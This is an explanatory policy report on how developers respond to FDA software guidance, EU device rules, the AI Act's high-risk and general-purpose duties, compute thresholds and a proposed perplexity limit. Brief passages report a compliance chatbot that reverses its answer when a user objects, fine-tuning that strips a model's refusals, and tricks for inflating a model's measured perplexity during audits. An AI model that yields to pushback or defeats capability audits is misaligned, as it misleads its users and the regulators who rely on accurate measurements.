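Some developers can avoid review altogether. Scope avoidance means designing or describing a system so that a rule does not apply to it, and US law offers a clear opportunity. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The law firm Covington lists four conditions:

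1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

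The FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly in its 2022 guidance, treating software as a device if it gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options or complete information to consider. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), notes that the FDA also treated software as a device if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease.

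Suppose a program compares a patient's record with a treatment guideline that recommends exactly one drug. Under the 2022 guidance, the developer could seek FDA review or make a list by adding drugs that the guideline does not recommend. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to build "artificial choice" into their tools. Covington reports that many also believed the FDA had gone beyond what Congress intended by giving great weight to the plural word "recommendations" in the statute.

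One reason for the FDA's caution was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. The 2022 guidance discussed it under the same condition. A doctor who sees several options has to think about which one fits, but that benefit disappears if the extra options are there only to satisfy the rule.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy without asking for public comment.

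| Software function | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and an established blood test | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device | Device that needs review |
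| Analyses a medical image | Device | Device |

In the first two cases, the software must still meet the other conditions. The FDA chose not to enforce the device rules but did not change its interpretation of the statute, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it can withdraw this enforcement discretion. Covington adds that the guidance does not explain how to decide whether only one option is "clinically appropriate". A developer who removes the extra options now would be wise to keep the list as a setting that can be turned back on.

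That setting would probably take little work, since a program that ranks treatments internally can show one or five of them with a small change to the screen. The rules on risk scores affect choices that are harder to change. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the same heart prediction would need FDA oversight if it used genetic data without established relevance to the recommendation. A developer who wants to avoid review therefore has to choose the inputs and the prediction period before training the model, because changing them later would usually mean training it again.

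Adding artificial options to a list would be a plausible response to the 2022 guidance, but there is no comparable evidence that developers did this. Covington, Frier Levitt, and Gonzalez and Newberger describe the policy or the criticism of it, but none of them names a product that a developer redesigned in this way. Release notes or screenshots from before and after the guidance could show whether any developer did.

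The FDA also reversed its position on some consumer products that day. It had warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable sensor, that estimating blood pressure made its product a medical device. The revised guidance allows such estimates if the sensor is non-invasive and the product is only for wellness and meets several other conditions. The product may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal. The wording of a notification can therefore determine whether the same sensor needs review.

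### European makers and a moving target

Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, asked makers of medical software how the EU's current rules had affected them. She emailed 691 recipients in April 2025 and received 35 replies. Thirty-one respondents said added costs had a significant or severe effect on their business. Six had cancelled a product launch, eight had discontinued a product, and six had withdrawn or were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market while selling it elsewhere.

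The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are. Companies with complaints had more reason to reply, and those that had already closed could not. It also covered costs and business decisions, not the structure of products.

Sixteen of the 35 companies in the study did not consider certification worthwhile when the buyer was an individual consumer. No more than four said the same about doctors, institutions, governments or insurers. Svempe suspects that many makers of low-risk tools deliberately stay in the wellness market to avoid certification. The answers fit that idea, but they do not show that any company removed a medical function to do so.

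According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU rules reduced innovation was based largely on such self-reports until 2026. The paper describes a new economic model of one way this could happen. A patent's term starts when the company files for it and keeps running while a notified body assesses the product, so a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales and makes development less attractive. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions.

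In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device rules. Software would start in Class I, which needs no assessment by a notified body, and move to a higher class if it influenced care in more serious situations. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to benefit, because the proposed wording would still put most medical software in Class IIa or above. A developer who dropped plans for an assessment because of the proposal could therefore still need one.

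The proposal would also introduce change plans similar to the American ones. Under the AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance already need no new assessment, but the Act does not specify how detailed the provider's description must be. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but point out that they cover only foreseeable changes. The plans would not cover a diagnostic model that learns continuously, or an AI agent that consults a medical database whose contents change daily.

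Another part of the proposal could encourage companies to keep their products outside the scope of regulation. Hospitals can already make devices for their own use without the usual conformity assessment if no equivalent product is on the market. Under the proposal, they could share these devices with other hospitals in some circumstances and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues warn that a company could supply software for which a hospital takes responsibility, and so reach patients without going through an assessment itself. If the proposal became law in this form, some companies might sell components for hospitals to assemble rather than sell finished devices.

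In late August 2026, Parliament was still considering amendments. Until the text is final, a maker cannot assume that a change plan approved in the United States will also work in Europe. Version records, reserved test cases and the ability to return to an older model would be useful under almost any final rules, while designing a system to depend on continuous learning is much riskier.

### What happened when the FDA reduced its requirements

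Rogers studied the opposite situation, in which the FDA moved established types of device to a lower class, and compared these devices with similar ones whose class did not change.

| Outcome | From Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses | From Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by 62%, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
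| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from only 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent filings |
| Serious harm | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% |

Companies could rarely predict these decisions. The FDA announced the change for contact lenses about ten years after deciding on it internally. Rogers found no unusual rise in patents beforehand, so the study measures how companies responded to a change in the rules rather than how they prepared for one.

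Patents about catheters, delivery systems and coatings became more common after devices moved to Class II, while patents about connectors and other parts became more common after devices moved to Class I. Rogers interprets the Class I change as a sign of modular design and cost reduction. Patent wording is only an indirect guide to how engineers build products, but these changes suggest that lighter rules affected the kind of work companies did as well as the amount.

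The fall in hospitalisations is surprising because the FDA had removed a safety review. Rogers attributes the fall to companies' greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of Class II devices substantial legal protection, which they lost when their products moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more assets to lose in court. Safety did not detectably improve after a 2015 deregulation of devices whose makers had no such protection to lose. Both findings support this explanation and imply that removing a review without increasing legal liability would not bring the same benefit.

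The results may not apply to AI. The FDA chose device types that it considered relatively safe, and only 12 of the moves from Class III to Class II met the study's criteria. Safety outcomes were also better for older technologies. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to Class II stops increasing the share of serious events once the type has been in use for about 30 years, and that moving one to Class I stops doing so after about 63 years. Most kinds of AI device are much younger than that.

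## What have developers built to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules?

No authority has yet checked a finished product against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the evidence on how developers have prepared comes mainly from interviews and surveys in which people describe their own work. Most describe classifying risks, writing documents and adding procedures, and few describe a feature in a working product.

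### From legal articles to components

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. They set goals and require certain records, but leave developers to work out which software components would satisfy them. The table below lists components that could satisfy each article in a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Other readings of the articles are possible.

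| Article | What it requires | Possible component in a CV-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life | A list of known risks, each with a test that a new version must pass |
| 10, data governance | Suitable training and test data | Lineage records that show where each file came from, how staff labelled it and which models used it |
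| 11, technical documentation | A current file showing how the system complies | Documents that engineers generate from the records of each version |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic recording of events | An event log |
| 13, transparency for deployers | Information that lets the employer interpret and use the output | Instructions, and a screen that explains what a score means |
| 14, human oversight | Effective oversight by people while the system is in use | Points where a recruiter can check, override or stop the ranking |
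| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Consistent performance and resistance to errors and attacks | Monitoring of error rates, a fallback for failures and access controls |

A company can write instructions or a list of risks late in a project, but lineage records are much harder to add then, because nobody may remember which employer supplied a file three years earlier.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, but the need to prove accuracy can determine how much data a company collects. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) forecast how the Act will affect AI that inspects medical devices in factories, and describe a common method for choosing the size of a validation test. To show with 95% confidence that an inspection is 99% reliable, a manufacturer needs ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(0.99), or about 299, test items without a single missed defect. A good factory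 may not produce enough defects to run such a test. A CV-screening company, by contrast, has plenty of applications but no agreed measure of a correct ranking.

### Two ways to build a log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring both by the provider after sale and of the system in operation. The article's text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, so developers of CV-screening systems have to decide which events to record.

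| | Loose design | Strict design |
|---|---|---|
| When the system writes an entry | Once for each batch of applications | Once for each applicant, and again when a recruiter acts |
| Contents | Time, job, model version, number of applicants, errors | The same, plus the applicant's reference number, score, main reasons for the score and the recruiter's decision |
| A question the log can answer | Which version ranked the applicants for this job? | Why did this applicant rank 340th, and did anyone read the application? |

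The loose log records events automatically. But if an update made the model rank older applicants lower, the log would not show it, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the log fails to identify risks.

The strict log takes up little space. Suppose the system ranks 10,000 applicants a month and logs two 5-kilobyte entries for each, one for the ranking and one for a recruiter's action. If the employer keeps entries for six months, the minimum the Act sets for deployers, the log holds 120,000 entries, or about 600 megabytes. Speed is not a problem either, because a recruitment tool handles far less traffic than the databases that slowed down badly in the GDPR experiments.

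Connecting the records is difficult because the recruiter often makes the decision in the employer's own software, so the two systems need a shared reference number for each applicant. The strict log also creates another store of personal data, which the company must be able to search and erase under the GDPR.

Some companies may record more than the law requires. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished part of the company's AI Act documentation, lists the minimum logging requirements for biometric systems as if they applied to every high-risk system. One item is the reference database against which the system checks its input, which a CV-ranking tool may not have. The mistake would probably add little work, because the company describes adding structured entries to its existing logging infrastructure.

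### Two ways to keep a person in control

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the employer to carry out, so some of them may be procedures in a manual.

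Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter spends two minutes on each application. In a loose design, the software ranks everyone and the recruiter reads the top 20, which takes 40 minutes. The recruiter can scroll further down, change the order or switch the ranking off. In a strict design, the software cannot reject anyone until a recruiter has opened the application and recorded a decision. Reviewing all 500 applications this way takes nearly 17 hours, so the employer loses most of the time savings it bought the software for.

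In both designs a person can intervene, but in the loose one nobody has to look at the other 480 applicants. A compromise would require the recruiter to also read 50 low-ranked applications chosen at random, bringing the total to two hours and 20 minutes. The Act does not specify which of these is enough. An interviewee from a large IT company raised this problem in a study by Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, asking whether the overseer had to work round the clock or just look at a report on Mondays.

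Until the European standards on logging and oversight are final, a developer could build a hiring system that keeps a record for each applicant and makes the approval step an optional setting. An employer could then start requiring approval without a new ranking model.

### What practitioners say they did

Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners in Germany in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. The clearest examples of completed work in the interviews are assessments. A project manager at an industry association described working out, before the law took effect, which risk category a product might fall into. The lead AI engineer at a small real-estate company described a flowchart for checking whether the Act affected a process.

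The same engineer said that a company would have to build "a complete layer" around the model to record its use and store the records for auditors. An interviewee from another large IT company said there should be "control gates" where a person reviews the output at critical points. Lawo and colleagues write that companies are investing in monitoring systems, but the interview passages they quote do not show that anyone had finished one.

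A product manager at a large retail software company described one technical measure already in use there, generalising data into profiles. But the researchers present this partly as a way to protect privacy, so the company might have done it for the GDPR alone. Several interviewees expected to reuse their GDPR procedures, and one thought the Act would change little for his company because it had already dealt with data protection.

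The study may have found few built features partly because of who took part. Only one of the seven participants had a degree in IT, and the researchers warn that their sample may underrepresent people in hands-on roles.

Developers had more to report a year later in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The most relevant account for CV screening comes from Empion, a human resources company. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, said the company had begun early, analysed risks, validated its systems and embedded "safety, testing and transparency mechanisms into our architecture".

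This is a direct claim about architecture, but Zerhusen did not say how the mechanisms work. She also said documentation and similar measures had always been part of good engineering at Empion, so the company might have built a similar system without the Act.

Other companies in the study mostly described procedures. A small legal technology company had added compliance and legal reviews to its development process. At Tiplu, which makes medical software, the head of compliance had worked with a machine learning developer for about a year and a half to turn the Act's requirements into internal processes. She thought human oversight was the only really new requirement for a company already subject to medical device law.

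The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association helped the researchers reach companies through its networks. These companies are probably better informed about the Act than most.

| Source | Features in a product | Plans and recommendations | Paperwork and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawo and colleagues | Data generalised into profiles | Monitoring layer, human control gates | Risk classification, flowcharts, reuse of GDPR procedures |
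| Hacker and colleagues | Safety, testing and transparency mechanisms at Empion | Further changes to internal processes at a legal technology company | Risk analyses, legal reviews, Tiplu's new processes |
| BAUER GROUP | None confirmed | Structured event logs | Unfinished compliance documentation |

Surveys cover more companies in less detail. Lawo and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of start-ups by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein. Most respondents considered record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation manageable, but fewer than a quarter found most of the requirements straightforward. Sixteen percent were considering giving up AI development or moving it out of the EU.

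Those start-ups were judging a draft, two years before the Act became law. Whether they found record-keeping manageable may have depended on whether they imagined one log entry per batch or one per applicant. The people Lawo and colleagues interviewed in 2024, however, described documentation as a costly extra burden. Threats to relocate were also only statements of intent, which start-ups had a reason to make while legislators were still negotiating.

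### What compliance checkers get wrong

A small developer without a lawyer may begin with a compliance checker, an online tool that assesses an AI system against the Act. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkers. They also entered six imaginary AI systems, including one for screening CVs, into the eight checkers that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

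Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules for deciding whether a system is banned or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and the European Commission's checker covered none. A developer could therefore find out from a checker that a CV-screening product is high-risk, but not what the product has to log.

The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user an instruction. Some hedging is appropriate, because how the law applies depends on facts that a questionnaire may not collect. But Tao and colleagues found that the reports often failed to distinguish missing facts from legal conditions.

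Some answers were plainly wrong:

- One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. Users with a lawful system had to give an inaccurate answer to continue.
- A chatbot wrongly classified a system as banned when it ran on the older model GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.
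- In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a checker that gives way so easily might also agree that a high-risk product is harmless.

None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

The makers of some checkers promise only to identify a risk category, and a tool that does this well is a useful start. Tao and colleagues did not establish a definitive legal answer for every case. They warn that weak reports could lead developers to leave out safeguards, but they did not follow any developers to see whether this happened.

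### Designing around the high-risk category

A company can also respond to the high-risk rules by trying to keep its system outside their scope. Even in a listed area such as recruitment, the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and certain activities that a person reviews, as FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* notes. However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by automatically predicting how well they will perform at work. Software that ranks applicants is therefore unlikely to qualify.

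The CV-screening company could narrow its product's intended purpose. If it removed the ranking and sold a tool that only copied names, dates and qualifications into a standard form, both the legal duties and the risk of an unfair ranking would probably disappear. Keeping the ranking but calling the product a document organiser would leave that risk in place. It might not remove the legal duties either, because an authority can consult the instructions and sales material to establish the intended purpose.

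Keeping a recruiter as the nominal decision-maker would probably achieve less, because the Act's list covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Developers might achieve more by having the recruiter score applicants first and the software then flag scores that look inconsistent with the recruiter's past decisions. This design is closer to what the exemption allows, although the rule on profiling could still apply.

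A third approach is to define the high-risk system narrowly. The company could sell the CV reader, the scoring service and the recruiter's screen as separate products and treat only the scoring service as high-risk. The log would then end when the score left that service, so it would not record the rejection, which happens on the recruiter's screen.

Even careful companies can't always tell whether a system is high-risk. Zanon Diaz and colleagues had to infer that factory inspection software is, because neither medical device law nor the current AI standards mention it.

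Hacker and colleagues report that some companies deliberately limit or avoid high-risk AI, even when this loses them business. Other companies describe their products in ways that make them seem less exposed to the Act, often by stressing distinctions it does not recognise, and put off a definite technical classification. The researchers do not identify a product that a company redesigned to avoid the high-risk category. Their findings support the claim that companies choose products and wording with the Act in mind, but the use of nominal decision-makers and tight system boundaries is still a prediction.

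Civil society groups in the same study worry about loopholes. One objected that the Act does not clearly define when AI contributes enough to a court's work to count as high-risk. But a company can also be right that its product falls outside a rule. Tiplu says its tool for drafting medical letters is not a medical device because it only supports documentation. Its customers were still unsure, and asked it to promise that the product would meet all present and future legal requirements.

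The duty to register systems that providers consider exempt may produce better evidence. AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper from a trade body for banks and other financial firms, called it an unnecessary administrative burden and supported its removal. Legislators kept the duty, so the register could eventually show how often providers claim the exemption and on what grounds.

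### Who paused after the delay?

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and business leaders and technology experts criticized the proposal within days, according to *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns* (Williams, 2025). *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by January, companies were slowing their investment in compliance and moving resources to other work because of the proposal. Bertuzzi's article is the most direct evidence of a pause, but it describes the industry as a whole and does not show which features companies stopped building.

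In January 2026, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) said banks and other financial firms were still preparing for the high-risk rules to apply that August and would continue. It asked for a fixed delay to December 2027 because the Commission's proposal to tie the start date to the readiness of technical standards would have left firms working towards several unknown deadlines. AFME also considered six months' notice far too short for such technical work.

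Legislators chose the fixed date, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported the banks' approval in June. Banks had to continue some of their work because the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility* presents the extra time as a chance to align AI governance with existing financial rules.

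Those existing rules help explain why a bank might continue preparing for the AI Act. N26, a German online bank, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with part of MaRisk, Germany's risk management rules for banks. If other banks are in a similar position, pausing their AI Act work would spare them little effort. A CV-screening start-up without similar duties could postpone much more of the work.

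The software company SAP gave a different reason to continue preparing. Shortly before the Commission's proposal, its representative said that SAP would not tell its teams to stop and relax if there were a delay, but would use the time to explain its technology to regulators and learn what they expected. The statement predates the delay, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what SAP did in 2026.

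### Relief for some, a penalty for others

Supporters of the delay argue that developers were being asked to build systems without knowing how those systems would be judged. Tiplu's head of compliance said she did not know how auditors would assess the company, or what it needed to do now and what it could postpone. For a developer in that position, waiting reduces the risk of building the wrong thing.

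Even before the delay, Zerhusen said that those who took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage, because they spent heavily while others ignored it, as there were no authorities to enforce it. Companies that prepared on time can reasonably complain about the delay, which gives competitors another 16 months without those costs.

How much a company loses by building early depends on whether its design meets the final standard. If it does, spending the money 16 months too soon costs about 12% of the amount, at the 10% discount rate used earlier for the loan software. If the standard requires a different design, the company may lose most of its investment and have to pay again. Running costs can matter more than either loss. For example, an employer that adopted the strict form of oversight would spend about 16 extra hours on every 500 applicants throughout the delay.

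Early preparation can also bring in business. Bertuzzi reports that experts warn early movers gain an advantage, and Hacker and colleagues found that customers had begun to include compliance clauses in tenders. But the business may not go to the companies that prepared the most, because some customers assume that large, established suppliers are more compliant.

Civil society groups opposed a delay for another reason. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected authorities to be lenient at first even without a delay. He argued that a formal delay would prevent them from pursuing even deliberate and very serious violations. He also feared it would ease the pressure to prepare and lead to the same discussion a year later.

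In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed those demands. On this view, developers will face much the same burden in 2027 as they would have in 2026.

The argument that the delay spares developers from building systems before they know the standards holds only if those standards arrive well before the new date. AFME had asked for a further extension if the standards were not complete by the end of 2026, but legislators kept the date fixed.

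## How do expected rules affect general-purpose models?

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were not delayed and have applied since August 2025. The heaviest duties depend on how much computation a model's training uses, which the developer largely decides before training starts. Statutes and official guidelines set out the legal thresholds in detail. There is little evidence on whether developers design models to stay below them, because most companies keep their training figures secret.

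### Where the lines are

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Lawmakers measure it in operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate the figure in advance, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same category, for instance because many businesses use it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add two more thresholds, one to help decide whether a model is general-purpose and one for companies that modify somebody else's model.

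| Line | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | Commission guidelines | A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, so its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data |
| 10^25 operations | AI Act | The provider must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
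| One third of the original model's training computation | Commission guidelines | A company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |

California's law applies its most demanding duties only to developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. The law's definitions may soon change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

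New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law uses the same 10^26 figure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them. California was still adding to its rules in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards.

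A federal threshold might be ten times lower. In October 2026, a draft bill written by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, circulated in Congress with a threshold of 10^25. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A developer planning a large training run at the end of 2026 therefore knows the current thresholds but not the ones that will apply when the model is ready.

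### Three ways to stay under a line

A developer who wanted to avoid these duties could train a smaller model and have it do more computation each time it is used. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and producing a token takes about 2 per parameter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 100 billion |
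| Training data | 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Training computation | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Tokens per answer, including reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Computation per answer | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |

Model B is under the EU's threshold and might match model A by reasoning for longer. But each of its answers takes five times as much computation, which cancels out the computation saved in training after about 5.6 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that number in eight weeks. Developers also usually teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. That stage counts towards the training total, and model B can use only 10^24 more operations before it reaches the threshold.

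In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes the training data for a smaller "student". Suppose a teacher with 300 billion parameters, trained with 2.7 × 10^25 operations, writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes 3 × 10^24 operations and training the student takes 9 × 10^23, a total of 3.9 × 10^24. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the student's total but does not mention the teacher's own training. If that training counted too, the student's total would be 3.1 × 10^25, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

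New York's legislature tried to close this gap in June 2025 by passing a version of its law that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for them cost more than $5 million. A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

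Companies that modify an existing model have even more room to stay outside the rules. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The addition alone is twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the second company does not become the provider of a new model because the addition is only 22% of the original. In California, the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. However, the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* quotes a definition under which a "frontier developer" must itself have used enough computation to meet the threshold, and the second company has not.

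This is partly deliberate, because a hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to repeat the original developer's safety tests. But the one-third test is a weak guide to risk, because a short round of training can remove a model's refusals using a tiny share of the original computation.

### Does anyone do this for legal reasons?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained this in December 2026 by crediting much of the recent progress to better algorithms, though it could at first look like avoidance of the state laws. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes his statement.

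Anthropic's lobbying supports McCandlish's account, because a company trying to avoid regulation by staying below a threshold would be unlikely to publish its figures and ask for a lower one. The company backed SB 53 and has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish said that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. According to IT之家, McCandlish also wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how fast AI accelerates research, not just the size of one training run.

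Developers have good commercial reasons to use less computation. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* describes how better software lets them reach the same capability with less training. Companies also spend heavily on experiments before committing to a long training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If efficiency tripled in a year, a model that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need only 4 × 10^25 a year later, and it would fall outside California's definition even if nobody had considered the law.

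The figures also cover most, but not all, of Anthropic's models. Forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

None of this rules out avoidance elsewhere. It would probably appear as a cluster of models just below a threshold, perhaps at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with few just above it. Researchers cannot look for such a cluster while companies treat their training compute figures as trade secrets. An internal memo comparing the legal status of two training runs would be better evidence, but no known case of avoidance is based on one.

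Efficiency gains are a problem for the law whether the compute threshold is high or low. McCandlish said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Sacks's objection to a lower threshold also has merit, because computation gets cheaper and more start-ups will eventually cross 10^25. Adding a revenue test, like the one California uses for its strictest duties, would partly address this objection.

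### A proposed limit on perplexity

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure their speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). No law uses this measure, but if companies expect one to, it could influence how they train models well before anyone drafts a rule.

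Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average this over the whole text and flip the sign. The result is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

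OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, and only after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that later model. This means GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model was close to choosing between two.

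Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". Under his proposal, they should not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

There may not be much time to agree on one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

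### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

He first objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. o3 has roughly the same loss and scores 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*,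 2026).

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* independently supports this point. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

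Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be very capable. More subtly, a developer could replace the model's prediction with a random token one time in ten during the test. The correct token would keep about 90% of its former probability, so the loss would rise by up to −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.86, and its developer could remove the randomness afterwards.

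An auditor who read the code would find that trick quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that competent auditors would probably notice the worst abuses and that companies could amend the standard as those abuses appeared. They are less sure about changes that have good technical reasons but could also raise a model's perplexity, such as training it to predict several tokens at once.

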